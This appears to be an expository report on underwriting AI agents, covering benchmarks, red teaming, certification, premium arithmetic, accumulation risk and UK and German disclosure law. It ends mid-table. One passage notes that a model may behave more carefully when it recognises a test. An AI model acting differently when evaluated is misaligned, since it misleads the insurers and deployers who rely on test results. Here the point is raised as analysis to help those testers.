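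Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a survey of 3,235 directors and executives in 24 countries, found that 21% of companies had a mature model for governing autonomous agents. But only 23% used such agents more than minimally, so many of the companies without a mature model may have had little to govern. In a survey by the broker Gallagher, reported by Insurance Journal, 93% of businesses were confident that they understood AI risks. A company could truthfully say both that it understands the risks and that its governance is immature, so an insurer that asks customers to rate themselves will get answers that depend heavily on the wording of the questions.

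Insurers have not settled on a method for pricing AI liability. A Gallagher Re executive quoted by The Royal Gazette asked whether they should base prices on past lawsuits or "actually plug into people's AI systems and stress-test them".

Trout and colleagues think insurers can learn to do this, and point to cyber insurance. They ranked 20 large American cyber insurance groups by loss ratio, the share of premiums that an insurer pays out in claims. The gap between the best five and the worst five grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware spread. They think choosing customers better explains part of the increase. However, any ranking by results will show a gap between top and bottom, and with only five insurers in each group, some may have just been lucky. The evidence would be stronger if the same insurers did best every year.

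### The available checks

An insurer that doesn't want to rely on the retailer's word can choose from several kinds of evidence.

| Check | What it can show | Who usually pays | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | How a model compares with others on standard tasks | The developer or an outside tester | Developers can train models for the test |
| Test of the deployed agent | How often the agent fails at its actual job | The deployer | The deployer chooses the tester and the questions |
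| Red teaming | What an attacker could make the agent do | The deployer | Testers who want repeat business may go easy |
| Fault injection | Whether the rest of the system contains a failure | The deployer | The engineers choose which parts to break |
| Certification | Whether the agent had the required safeguards when audited | The deployer | The certifier earns more if more companies apply |
| Insurer's technical review | How likely a defined failure is | The insurer, which recovers the cost through premiums | The insurer may define failure too narrowly |

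An insurer that pays for testing has to recover the cost from the minority of applicants who buy a policy. If it spends $5,000 testing each applicant and a third of them buy, each policy has to cover $15,000 of testing. A deployer that pays for its own test can show the result to several insurers, but it may pick a lenient tester. A sensible compromise is for the deployer to pay a tester from a list the insurer has approved.

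### Gallagher Re's case against benchmarks

Benchmark scores are tempting because an underwriter can look them up for nothing. In June 2026 the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warned that they are "not designed to predict real-world loss". Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) lists its five objections:

- Benchmarks measure performance rather than behaviour, so a model with a high score may still invent facts or make inconsistent decisions.
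- Developers increasingly train models on benchmark material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable.
- Models trained to pass the same narrow tests may come to behave alike.
- Current tests don't measure whether one fault could affect many policyholders at once.
- Users can give an AI system an effectively infinite variety of inputs, and fixed safeguards can't cover them all.

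The best models also score too similarly on benchmarks for an underwriter to tell them apart. Gallagher Re noted that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 95% on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet about 98% on HumanEval, a programming test. An underwriter can learn little from either score about how well a model would handle refunds.

Gallagher Re thinks better benchmarks are possible. It pointed to an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that scores hallucination and how well models judge their own knowledge. Running the firm's broader Intelligence Index on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000. That is too much to spend on one small policy, but cheap for an insurer with a thousand customers who use the model.

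The same report raised a problem with models that outsiders can't test. Anthropic had released Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to a vetted group of partners. "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced," said Ed Pocock, Gallagher Re's global head of cyber security, according to Global Reinsurance. Pocock expects insurers to charge extra for the uncertainty, or to treat a developer's size and brand as signs of safety. More customers might then choose the same few developers.

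Pocock's claim is too strong for most deployers. The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos and published its findings, so a restricted release doesn't rule out independent testing. A retailer with access to a restricted model could also let its insurer's tester use the agent it runs on that model, if the developer's terms allow it. The agent's failures matter more to the premium than those of the model alone. Restricted access is a more serious problem for an insurer that wants to compare models before any customer uses them.

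### Testing the retailer's own agent

A test of the deployed agent avoids several of these objections because it measures behaviour on the job the insurer is covering. If the retailer ran the test itself, the insurer can check the result with little work by re-marking a random sample, say 200 of the 5,000 transcripts. If the retailer counted correctly, the sample will contain no wrong promises about 82% of the time, and three or more less than once in 800 times. Finding three or more would be strong evidence that the retailer missed or hid some failures.

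A sample with no failures is much weaker evidence. Finding none in 200 transcripts is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.5%, 15 times what the retailer reported. The check detects serious undercounting but can't confirm the exact figure. It also can't show whether the retailer chose easy questions, so the insurer should add some of its own.

Testers can find more with deeper access to the agent, so Trout and colleagues suggest that underwriters charge meaningfully less if an applicant provides it. The discount would also give deployers a reason to share sensitive findings in confidence.

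Red-teaming results are harder to turn into a price. *Insuring Generative AI*, a paper by the German reinsurer Munich Re, proposes simulating many privacy attacks and using the success rate to estimate how often losses will occur. But the insurer also needs to know how many attacks to expect. If 2% of attempts succeed, 100 attempts a year would cause 2 leaks and 10,000 would cause 200. The retailer's logs of suspicious messages give a rough count, though they miss attacks that nobody noticed.

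Fault injection, the "chaos testing" mentioned earlier, is most useful when a deployer relies on one safeguard to catch another's mistakes. Trout and colleagues describe a study in which the same scam targeted two AI agents. Both correctly judged it fake, but they then took each other's agreement as confirmation instead of checking independently, so they would have been just as confident if both had been wrong.

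Suppose the retailer has a second agent check the first one's refunds, and each misses 10% of fraudulent requests. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of fraudulent requests get past both. If both agents use the same model and tend to miss the same requests, as many as 10% could get through. The insurer can test for this overlap by submitting requests known to fool the first agent and counting how many the second one stops. The retailer should run this test on a copy of its system so that it doesn't pay out real money.

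### Certification under AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works. According to the auditing firm Schellman, AIUC helps a company seeking certification fix any gaps, then tests its agent for problems such as hallucinations, data leaks and unsafe use of tools. An independent auditor then examines the evidence. Sensiba, another auditor, says this includes the live system's code, configuration and logs, and that the agent has to face thousands of adversarial prompts.

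Certification gives an insurer much better evidence than a ticked box. But a certificate shows only that an agent met a standard, not how much its failures would cost. Trout and colleagues give the example of two certified agents, one trading for a brokerage and the other summarising documents for a law firm. The first could cause far larger losses. An insurer should therefore also ask for the test results behind the certificate.

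AIUC maintains the standard, helps companies meet it, tests their agents and sells insurance, and these roles could conflict. Fortune (2025) reported that its early investors included Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, whose models many certified agents may use. Outside auditors reduce the problem. One of them, Schellman, stresses that it acts only as an assessor and doesn't advise. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes a similar role for BSI, the British standards organisation, which audits companies' policies and operational controls. But AIUC runs the technical tests itself after helping the company prepare for them, so it may be reluctant to conclude that its own advice didn't work.

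Trout and colleagues see the link with insurance as a strength, because most firms that assess AI lose little if they approve a bad system, whereas an insurer has to pay the claims. By some estimates Britain has more than 500 AI assurance firms, few if any of them accredited by the national accreditation body. The case for the link is good if the company that certifies an agent also bears a substantial part of the losses, but weaker if it only earns commission and other insurers pay the claims.

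They would eventually like a numerical score for AI agents, similar to the Insurance Services Office's fire ratings. The Office scores communities from 0 to 105.5 on how well they can fight fires, and property insurers use the scores to set premiums. A score would be more useful than a pass because an insurer could offer a discount for each improvement. But property insurers have had a century of fires to check their ratings against. AIUC launched publicly only in July 2025, so there has been little time to learn whether certified agents cause fewer claims.

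### Technical reviews by insurers

Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, when it covered one that detects fraud. Under Munich Re's aiSure product, a vendor can promise that its model will catch at least 99% of fraudulent transactions, and the insurer pays the resulting losses if the model catches fewer.

Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a two-step review. Munich Re first examines how the customer built and maintains the model, looking for problems such as training data that doesn't resemble real use. It then uses past results to estimate how likely the model is to underperform. The premium depends on the model's quality and on how stable its performance is.

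This works well for fraud detection, because investigators can usually establish later whether a transaction was fraudulent. But an agent may have many acceptable ways to reply to a customer. For generative AI, Munich Re therefore wants a single defined task, clear limits on what users can enter, an agreed definition of a false answer and a representative test. The retailer could probably insure against wrong promises about refunds on these terms, but it would be much harder to insure everything the agent might say.

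Munich Re has a strong reason to estimate the failure rate accurately, since it pays if the estimate is too low, but less reason to choose a threshold that is generous to the retailer. Suppose the agent normally makes wrong promises in 0.1% of conversations, and the policy pays only above 0.5%. The failure rate could quadruple without triggering a payment. Before buying such a policy, the retailer should work out how often it would have paid on last year's results.

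AgentInsured, an anonymous website, describes Armilla as a specialist evaluator that is also a Lloyd's coverholder, a firm that insurers authorise to accept risks on their behalf. The people who test an agent can then help decide whether to insure it, which makes an underwriter less likely to misread a technical report.

A coverholder usually earns commission on the policies it sells, while the insurers behind it pay the claims. At a 15% commission, a policy with a $75,000 premium would earn the coverholder $11,250, even if the insured AI agent later caused a disaster. The insurers can correct this by making part of the commission depend on how the policies perform. They should also have someone other than the coverholder retest a few agents each year.

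### From a test result to a premium

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* sets out a schematic formula for pricing an AI agent:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specification × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The expected loss is the average cost of a claim (severity) multiplied by the chance that one use of the agent leads to a claim (probability) and the number of uses (exposure). The next two terms adjust the expected loss for the agent's design and the industry. The accumulation loading is an extra charge for the risk that many customers suffer losses at once.

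Suppose the retailer's agent handles 2 million conversations a year, one wrong promise in 50 leads to a claim, and the average claim costs $1,500. The expected loss follows from the test:

- The agent made 5 wrong promises in 5,000 conversations, a rate of 0.1%.
- At that rate, 2 million conversations produce 2,000 wrong promises.
- One in 50 of those becomes a claim, which makes 40 claims.
- At $1,500 each, the claims cost $60,000.

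If the insurer multiplies this by 0.9 for good safeguards, 1.0 for the retail sector and 1.25 for accumulation risk, it gets $67,500. With a profit margin of 10%, the premium is $75,000. (These multipliers are only illustrations, because Trout and colleagues don't suggest values.)

The formula leaves out expenses. If commission, claims handling and testing take another 30% of the premium, the insurer has to divide by 0.6 instead of 0.9 and charge $112,500. An insurer could also count the same safeguard twice. If the retailer ran the test with its refund filter switched on, the 0.1% rate already reflects the filter, and a further discount for it would make the premium too low.

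Safeguards that a test doesn't measure, such as staff who can stop the agent at night, are better reasons for a discount. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers offer up to 25% off for excellent security, and nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering reports. Some insurers are considering basing prices on how well a company governs its AI, according to Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan of the law firm Slaughter and May.

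The biggest weakness of the $60,000 estimate is that it depends on only five failures. Another 5,000 conversations might easily have produced two or nine. The table shows how much the expected loss could vary by chance alone.

| Test result | Estimated expected loss | Range at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 failures in 5,000 | $60,000 | About $19,000 to $140,000 |
| 50 failures in 50,000 | $60,000 | About $45,000 to $79,000 |
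| No failures in 5,000 | $0 | Up to about $36,000 |

If an insurer expects to pay $60,000, the true loss could therefore be a third of that or more than twice as much. The last row shows that even a perfect result doesn't justify a premium of zero. With no failures in 5,000 conversations, the true failure rate could still be 0.06%, which would mean 1,200 wrong promises a year, 24 claims and a loss of $36,000.

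A test ten times as large narrows the range considerably, but it may not be worth the money. If each conversation costs 50 cents to run and mark, the extra 45,000 conversations cost $22,500, more than a third of the expected loss. For a small shop, even the original test would probably cost more than the premium.

Insurers can often learn more from a deployer's test by combining it with results they already have for similar agents, which actuaries call credibility weighting. Suppose similar agents fail in 0.2% of conversations on average, and the insurer gives that average as much weight as 5,000 test conversations. It adds the 10 failures it would expect from an average agent to the retailer's 5 and divides by the combined 10,000 conversations. The resulting rate is 0.15%, and the expected loss is $90,000. For an agent with no failures in the test, the rate would be 0.1% and the expected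 loss $60,000. A retailer with a good result still pays less than the average of $120,000, but it can't get nearly free cover from one lucky test. The method works only if different deployers' tests are similar enough to compare.

The other inputs are uncertain too. If one wrong promise in 25 led to a claim, the expected loss would double to $120,000. Because there have been few AI claims, Trout and colleagues suggest using the cost of similar incidents that don't involve AI. The retailer could start with what it pays when its staff promise a customer the wrong thing. It should then check whether customers complain more or less often about an AI agent than about staff.

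### What the calculation misses

The ranges in the table assume that the test conversations resemble real ones. Suppose the retailer's tests left out questions about cancelled holiday orders, which make up 5% of real conversations, and the agent makes wrong promises in 1% of those conversations. The overall failure rate is then 0.145% instead of 0.1%, and the expected loss is $87,000. Testing another 50,000 conversations without holiday orders would narrow the range, but the estimate would still be too low.

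A model may also behave more carefully when it recognises a test. Test customers often write tidier messages than real ones, and they never follow up about missing parcels. To check for a difference, the insurer can ask the retailer to review a random sample of real conversations. If the agent makes wrong promises in 0.3% of those, the insurer should work from an expected loss of $180,000, whatever the test showed. The retailer will have to pay for the mistakes whether the difference comes from the model's behaviour or the choice of test questions.

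Rare, severe losses are almost impossible to find by testing ordinary conversations. Suppose an AI agent has a 1 in 200 chance each year of causing a $5 million loss, for example by sending customer records to a criminal. That adds $25,000 to the expected annual loss. If a single conversation can cause the loss and the agent handles 2 million conversations a year, the chance per conversation is about 1 in 400 million, so a test of 5,000 conversations would almost certainly miss it.

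Such losses may be becoming more important. Trout and colleagues estimate that harmful incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, though they warn that the data are noisy. The worst cases grew over the same period. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over false statements by Google's AI search feature that allegedly cost Wolf River contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. A retailer's agent could also make a damaging false statement about a supplier, and an average claim of $1,500 does not reflect that risk.

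The insurer therefore has to estimate severe losses separately, using red-team findings, permission limits and past lawsuits. It can also cap its payout at, for example, $1 million, which reduces its share of the expected severe loss from $25,000 to $5,000. The retailer still bears the other $4 million if the loss happens.

### When one fault affects many customers

So far the calculation has treated each retailer separately. An insurer with 1,000 similar retailers would expect to pay $60 million a year. If their agents fail independently, lower losses at some retailers will mostly offset higher losses at others. Losses won't offset each other this way when a fault in a shared model affects all the retailers.

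Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* reports that an outage at a major technology provider in November 2025 caused estimated losses of $5 billion to $15 billion. The losses did not come from an AI model's mistakes, but a faulty model update could spread in the same way. Trout and colleagues think accumulation risk from AI is currently low, or manageable through exclusions, but expect this to change quickly.

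Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that an update makes every retailer's agent ten times as error-prone for a month. Each retailer's losses for that month would rise from the usual $5,000 to $50,000. Across 1,000 retailers, the insurer would have to pay an extra $45 million.

The bad update adds only $900 a year to each retailer's expected loss (2% of $45,000), but the insurer has to be able to pay the $45 million whenever a bad update happens. If keeping that much capital available costs 8% a year, the insurer needs another $3.6 million a year, or $3,600 from each retailer. The accumulation loading is then $4,500, or 7.5% of the original expected loss, and most of it pays for capital rather than claims.

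The loading would fall if the retailers used different models. Suppose the retailers were divided equally among four models, each with the same 2% risk. If only one model failed at a time, the insurer would need $11.25 million instead of $45 million, and each retailer's share of the capital cost would fall from $3,600 to $900. The insurer can make this calculation only if its customers disclose which models they use.

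The insurer would also have to check that the models fail independently, which Gallagher Re doubts. Suppose it gives the same 5,000 requests to agents built on two different models, and each agent fails on 50. If the failures were unrelated, both agents would fail on the same request an average of 0.5 times. If they both fail on 30 of the same requests, the models have similar weaknesses, and dividing customers between them would protect the insurer much less than the simple calculation implies.

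The formula multiplies the expected loss by a loading. This works for a fault that raises every agent's failure rate by the same proportion, but not for one that costs every customer about the same, such as a flaw that exposes all their data. A careful retailer would then pay too little for accumulation risk and a careless one too much. For this second kind of fault, the insurer should add a fixed charge based on the model and the data the agent can reach.

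The policy's wording can also change the price, because many policies have a clause that treats related losses as one. Suppose the retailer pays the first $1,000 of each loss, and each of its 40 claims costs $1,500. If they count as separate losses, the insurer pays $500 on each, or $20,000. If they count as one loss because a single faulty instruction caused them all, the insurer pays $59,000. Trout and colleagues point out that such clauses are notoriously hard to interpret, and that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. They suggest that AI policies state what links a group of losses, such as one bad dataset. The retailer and its insurer would then know before any claim whether the 40 losses would count as one.

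## Updating disclosures and penalising wrong ones

A proposal form describes the retailer's AI agent on the day the retailer signs it, but the policy usually lasts a year. Suppose the insurer prices the policy in January using the same figures as before, 2 million conversations a year and a 0.1% rate of wrong promises, which give an expected loss of $60,000. In February the vendor moves the agent to a cheaper model, and the rate of wrong promises doubles to 0.2%. In March the retailer adds the agent to its phone app, and use grows to 3 million conversations a year. The expected loss is now $180,000 (6,000 wrong promises leading to 120 claims of $1,500 each), although every answer on the form was true when the retailer gave it.

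New tools and permissions mostly affect the worst loss rather than the average one. If the retailer also starts letting the agent send email in March, the agent can leak customer data it could previously only read. Better models add to this risk because deployers trust them with more. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, which would make it about eight times as long by the next renewal.

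Lawyers writing for Law360 advise dating the answers on the form. This protects the retailer if the system changes later, but the insurer still doesn't learn about the change.

### English law during the policy

The duty of fair presentation in the *Insurance Act 2015* applies before the contract begins. It applies again if the two sides vary the policy, but then covers only changes in the risk that are relevant to the variation. The British retailer has to disclose the new model if it asks in June to double its cover for the agent, but probably not if it only asks to add a warehouse.

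An increase in risk after a policy is sold generally has no effect on the insurer's obligations, so the insurer bears the extra risk. Smith calls this rule well established in *The effect of subsequent increases of risk on contracts of insurance*. Lawyers disagree about whether there is an exception. According to Insurance Law Monthly's *Change in risk*, a policy stays in force if a change only makes a loss more likely, but ends automatically if the change makes the risk entirely different. In *Swiss Re v United India* (2005), a judge found that the risk had become entirely different. Smith thinks there is no real exception, and that an insurer can rely on a change only if the policy's wording allows it.

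On either view, the retailer keeps its cover when its agent's error rate doubles. The disagreement would matter more if the online pharmacy insured a chatbot that quoted opening hours and then let it advise on doses.

Because the general rule gives insurers little protection, many write their own clauses requiring customers to report increased risk, according to the legal blog InsureReinsure. English courts have often read these clauses narrowly. *Ansari v New India* (2009), a case about a fire, shows how broadly one can apply.

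Mr Ansari let a building to a friend and told his insurer that an automatic sprinkler system protected it. The policy would end on "any material change in the facts stated in the Proposal Form", unless the insurer agreed in writing to continue it. Before a fire at the building, someone had turned the sprinklers off indefinitely and pushed a filing cabinet against the control handle. Mr Ansari knew they were off and hadn't told the insurer. The Court of Appeal held that the policy had ended.

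However, the court counted a change as material only if it took the risk outside what the parties could reasonably have contemplated, according to Pinsent Masons' *Ansari v New India Assurance Limited*. This test is much narrower than the one for materiality before a policy is sold. A short shutdown for repairs, for example, would not have ended the policy.

An ordinary model update would therefore probably not breach a clause like Mr Ansari's, because anyone who insures an AI agent can expect its model to change. Permanently switching off the refund limit probably would. The court also contrasted sprinklers, which are always ready to work, with a burglar alarm, which someone has to set. Saying that a building has an alarm doesn't, on its own, promise that anyone will keep using it. A refund limit built into the payment system resembles the sprinklers, while staff review of refunds is closer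 to the alarm. An insurer that wants the reviews to continue all year should say so in the policy.

### German law on increased risk

German law imposes a general duty to report increases in risk. Under section 23 of the *Insurance Contract Act 2008 (Germany)* (2016), a policyholder may not increase the insured risk, or let someone else increase it, without the insurer's consent. It must tell the insurer without undue delay if it later realises that it has done so, or if the risk increases for reasons outside its control.

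A German retailer would therefore need its insurer's consent before giving its agent access to email, if this made a serious loss noticeably more likely. If the vendor switches to a worse model without asking, the retailer has to report the change once it learns of it. The insurer might argue that the retailer needed consent for this too, because it let the vendor increase the risk by accepting automatic updates. The retailer could reply that section 27 exempts increases that are immaterial or that the parties can be taken to have agreed to cover. Ordinary growth in sales would usually fall under that exemption. German courts also expect an increase to last, so a filter that fails for an hour probably wouldn't count.

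Sections 24 and 25 let the insurer end the policy, exclude the new risk, or charge a premium that reflects it. If the insurer excludes the risk or raises the premium by more than 10%, the retailer can end the policy.

Section 26 deals with losses that happen in the meantime. Suppose the vendor changes the model on 1 February, and the retailer learns of it on 3 February and deliberately says nothing. If the insurer should have been told by 6 February, it still has to pay for a loss on 20 February, but not for one on 20 March. If the retailer was grossly negligent instead, the insurer can reduce the payment according to how serious the fault was. It pays in full if the negligence was ordinary. It also has to pay if the new model had nothing to do with the loss.

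The insurer has one month to act once it learns of an increased risk. If it does nothing and a loss happens later, it has to pay, as CMS also notes. The German rules therefore give both sides a reason to act quickly, but they don't specify which changes to an AI agent count as an increased risk. As with disclosure before the sale, large companies can agree on different rules.

### Four ways to keep the insurer informed

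A policy can fill the gap in English law, or make the German duty more precise, by stating what the deployer must report. It can do this in four main ways.

| Method | Burden on the deployer | Privacy cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of changes to report | Low, if the engineers have seen the list | Low | The list leaves out the change that matters, or staff forget it |
| Periodic retesting | Several days of work for each test | Low, if testers invent the customers | The agent changes between tests, or the test is too small |
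| Incident notice | Low until something goes wrong | Moderate, because a report may identify customers | The report arrives after the harm, and a company that looks less reports less |
| Automatic usage data | High at first, then low | High, if it includes conversations | The insurer collects the data but nobody reads it |

Retesting works best for common failures. Suppose the retailer repeats its fraud test every quarter with 500 new requests, and the agent's failure rate doubles from 3% to 6%. If the insurer treats 23 or more failures as a warning, it will detect the change more than 90% of the time. When nothing has changed, about 3% of tests will give a false alarm. Wrong promises are much rarer, and if their rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, a test of 5,000 conversations with the same false alarm rate will detect the change only about half the time.

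A quarterly test can also miss a bad update for almost three months. The retailer would do better to retest whenever the model changes and use scheduled tests only as a backup.

An incident notice is easier to write, but the insurer could respond by raising the retailer's premium. The insurer can reduce this worry by promising that a reported near miss won't affect the premium before renewal.

Browne Jacobson's *Why continuous monitoring will define AI insurance* argues for insurers collecting data automatically, which could include error rates, signs that the agent's behaviour is drifting, counts of how often people override it, and records of updates. The firm expects some insurers to treat monitoring as a minimum requirement and to offer less cover, or none, to companies without it. It also warns underwriters to judge how good the monitoring is, not only whether it exists, and Travelers'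 experience with ICS supports that advice.

An insurer rarely needs the conversations, which could include addresses, complaints and, for the pharmacy, illnesses. The retailer could send a daily summary with the model version, the number of conversations, the number and value of refunds, and whether each filter was on. This would show a change of model or a jump in refunds without identifying any customer. It wouldn't show that the agent had started making wrong promises, so the insurer would still need tests or incident reports.

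Monitoring data can also create obligations for the insurer. In July 2026 Browne Jacobson asked whether an insurer that learns of a changed risk through monitoring must act on it. In Germany, the one-month deadline probably means it must once a responsible person at the insurer knows of the change, but it is less clear what happens if the information is only in a database. In Britain, the daily summaries may count at renewal as information the insurer ought to know, if the underwriter can readily access them. An insurer should therefore not collect data unless it has someone to read it.

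The retailer has its own reason to be wary, because after a claim the insurer could search a year of data for an alert the retailer missed. Browne Jacobson expect disputes over gaps in logs, slow responses to alerts and "known issues" that the data revealed. A fair policy would stop the insurer from relying on an alert that it also received and ignored.

A short list and incident notices are enough for the small shop. The large retailer should add a retest after each model change. The pharmacy's insurer could reasonably ask for all four.

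### A reporting list for the retailer

A vague clause, such as a duty to report "any material change in the use of AI", would leave the retailer unsure what to report. The sample list below is for the large retailer, whose agent can issue refunds of up to $500 on its own, with a total limit of $5,000 a day.

| When to report | What to report |
|---|---|
| Before the change | The agent gains a new power to move money, change records or send messages outside the company |
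| Before the change | The retailer raises either refund limit |
| Before the change | The agent starts a new job in which a mistake could injure someone |
| Within 24 hours | A safeguard described on the proposal form has been off for a full day |
| Within 5 working days of learning of it | The vendor replaces the model or moves to a new major version |
| Within 5 working days of learning of it | A retest finds at least 1.5 times as many failures as the retailer disclosed, for the same number of requests |
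| Within 5 working days of learning of it | The agent leaks any customer's data, causes or nearly causes a loss above $5,000, or makes the same mistake with 20 customers |
| At the end of the month | Conversations exceed the forecast by more than 50% |

The deadlines for events outside the retailer's control run from the day it learns of them, because it can't report an update that the vendor hasn't mentioned.

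The retailer should not have to tell the insurer when it rewords the agent's instructions, installs minor updates that pass its tests or grows within its forecast. If it had to report every change, it might send 200 notices a year, and the insurer could easily miss the one about email access.

The insurer needs deadlines too. It could have ten working days to accept a change, ask for a test or propose a new price, and if it doesn't reply, the change would count as accepted. For a change the retailer didn't choose, such as a new model, cover should continue while the insurer decides. Otherwise, the retailer could lose its cover because of a vendor's decision, even though the retailer reported it promptly.

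### Disclosure as a condition of cover

Some insurers have begun to change their standard policy wording to make disclosure a condition of cover. The law firm Ropes & Gray reports that these changes, called endorsements, require policyholders to disclose their use of AI and how they govern it. The firm thinks the endorsements matter because the quality of a company's governance can then determine whether the insurer pays a claim at all, as well as the price of the policy. It doesn't say how many insurers use them, so it is hard to tell how common they are.

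The firm advises businesses to keep an inventory of their AI uses and update it whenever a use begins or expands. That is good advice because an inventory from January could put the retailer in breach by March if the condition applies throughout the policy. But the retailer should also try to change the condition. It might break a requirement to "maintain an appropriate AI governance framework" by holding one committee meeting late, and neither side could be sure until a court decided. A requirement that the payment system enforce a daily limit of $5,000 is much easier to follow and check. Browne Jacobson expects policies to move towards promises the parties can measure.

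Conditions can also apply after a loss. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. These reports would help insurers learn from incidents, but they should not delay payment to an injured person when the cause is already clear.

### Remedies for a wrong disclosure

A British insurer that discovers the retailer's presentation was unfair has a remedy under section 8 of the *Insurance Act 2015* only if it proves that, after a fair presentation, it would have refused the contract or agreed only to different terms. The remedy depends on whether the retailer acted deliberately or recklessly, which the insurer must also prove. An insured is reckless if it did not care whether it was in breach, and the *Insurance Act 2015 Explanatory Notes* describe this as worse than carelessness. An innocent mistake still gives the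 insurer a remedy, but usually a milder one.

Schedule 1 sets out the remedies:

| What happened | What the insurer can do |
|---|---|
| The breach was deliberate or reckless | Avoid the policy, refuse all claims and keep the premium |
| The breach was innocent or careless, and the insurer would have refused the contract | Avoid the policy and refuse all claims, but return the premium |
| The breach was innocent or careless, and the insurer would have set different terms | Apply those terms as if they had been in the policy from the start |
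| The breach was innocent or careless, and the insurer would have charged more | Reduce what it pays on claims in proportion |

The proportionate reduction uses this formula:

Share of the claim paid = premium charged ÷ premium that the insurer would have charged

Suppose the retailer honestly but wrongly told its insurer that staff checked every large refund. It paid a premium of £60,000, and the insurer can show that it would have charged £100,000 had it known the truth. The insurer then has to pay only 60% of each claim. On a £2 million claim, it pays £1.2 million, and the retailer bears the other £800,000 because it underpaid its premium by £40,000.

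The insurer applies the reduction last, to what it would otherwise have had to pay. If the policy had a limit of £1 million, the insurer would pay 60% of £1 million, or £600,000, on the same claim. If the limit covered the whole claim but the insurer would also have added a £250,000 deductible, it would subtract the deductible first and pay 60% of the remaining £1.75 million, or £1.05 million.

The reduction applies even to claims unconnected with the mistake. If the same policy covers visitors who slip in the retailer's warehouse, the insurer can pay only 60% of those claims too. Under German law, by contrast, an insurer that withdraws from a policy over a wrong answer that wasn't fraudulent must still pay for a loss that has already happened if the undisclosed fact had nothing to do with it.

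The hardest part for AI is proving what the insurer would have charged if the disclosure had been correct. If the premium would have been £75,000, the insurer has to pay £1.6 million of the £2 million claim. If it would have been £150,000, the insurer pays only £800,000. An insurer with no settled way to price AI agents therefore has an incentive to decide, after the claim, that it would have charged a high price. The two sides can prevent much of this dispute by attaching a short price table to the policy, showing, for example, the premium with and without staff review.

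Schedule 1 has separate rules for a wrong disclosure about a variation that mostly leave the original cover unchanged. If the retailer adds a second agent in June and misdescribes it by honest mistake, an insurer that would have refused the addition can treat it as if it never happened. The first agent's cover is unaffected if the premium rose or stayed the same when the second was added.

### Broken promises and terms that don't matter to the loss

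An insurer may also ask for a warranty, a promise that the insured has to keep exactly. Before the 2015 Act, an insured that broke a warranty lost its cover from that moment, even if it remedied the breach before any loss. Jing (2014) compared the old English rule with the civil-law approach to changing risks and found the English penalties much harsher. Gurses (2018) says section 10 of the 2015 Act overcame some of the warranty's "draconian consequences".

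Under section 10, a breach suspends cover until the insured remedies it. Suppose the retailer warrants that staff will review every refund above £500, and the reviews stop from 3 to 17 March. The insurer doesn't have to pay for a bad refund on 10 March but does for one on 20 March. It can also refuse to pay for a later loss caused by something that happened during the gap. If the agent approved a fraudulent refund on 10 March and the money left the retailer's account on 20 March, the retailer would probably have no cover for it.

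Section 11 of the Insurance Act 2015 stops an insurer from relying on a breach of a term that is irrelevant to the loss. It covers terms that would tend to reduce a particular kind of loss, or losses at a particular place or time. The insured must show that the breach could not have increased the risk of the actual loss in the circumstances in which it happened. The *Insurance Act 2015 Explanatory Notes* give the example of a flooded building with the wrong window locks. The insurer should pay because the locks couldn't have made the flood worse.

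The missing refund reviews are also irrelevant if the agent libels a supplier on 10 March, or if it makes a false refund of £200, which staff would never have reviewed. But they matter for a false refund of £800, even if the reviewers would probably have approved it, because the test is whether the breach could have increased the risk, not whether it caused the loss. Section 11 probably wouldn't have helped Mr Ansari, because turning off sprinklers clearly makes a serious fire more likely.

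Section 11 doesn't apply to a term that defines the risk as a whole, such as a rule that the insured won't use a vehicle commercially. Gurses considers sorting terms under section 11 central to how the reform works, and this will be difficult with AI policies. A term such as "The agent will not give medical advice" might define the whole risk or only reduce one kind of loss. A general governance condition is even harder to classify, because good governance slightly reduces many kinds of loss. A deployer that has broken such a condition may find it almost impossible to show that the breach could not have increased the risk of the loss that occurred.

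A British insurer can agree on harsher terms with a business than these protections provide, if the terms are clear and the insurer does enough to draw them to the customer's attention. But it can't contract out of section 9, which prevents it from turning all the answers on a proposal form into warranties. The retailer should therefore look for separate warranties about AI in the policy itself.

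### How harsh the penalties should be

The main argument for harsh penalties is that mild ones may leave lying profitable. Suppose the retailer has a 4% chance each year of a £2 million claim, for an expected loss of £80,000. The right premium is £100,000, but the retailer can get the policy for £60,000 by hiding its failed tests. If the only penalty is the proportionate reduction, the insurer pays 60% of the claim and the retailer bears the other £800,000. Even if the insurer uncovered the lie after every claim, this would cost the retailer an average of £32,000 a year, less than the £40,000 it saves on the premium.

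Even the harshest penalty depends on someone discovering the lie. If the insurer always found out, avoidance would cost the company £80,000 a year on average, twice what it would save by lying. If the insurer found out only half the time, the average cost would fall to £40,000, the same as the saving. A real company might still be honest, since it buys insurance because it fears a large loss.

British law reserves its harshest remedy for deliberate or reckless breaches, which seems right. A retailer that honestly misunderstands a question about a fast-changing technology can learn to be careful without losing all its cover. In California, even unintentional concealment can let the insurer rescind the policy. That gives companies a stronger reason to check their answers, but it also punishes those that checked and still got something wrong.

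The people who suffer most from avoidance may have had no part in the disclosure. Suppose the pharmacy's agent recommends a dangerous dose, a child is badly injured, and a court awards the family £2 million. The pharmacy can pay only £300,000 itself.

| What the insurer does | Insurer pays | Pharmacy pays | Family goes without |
|---|---|---|---|
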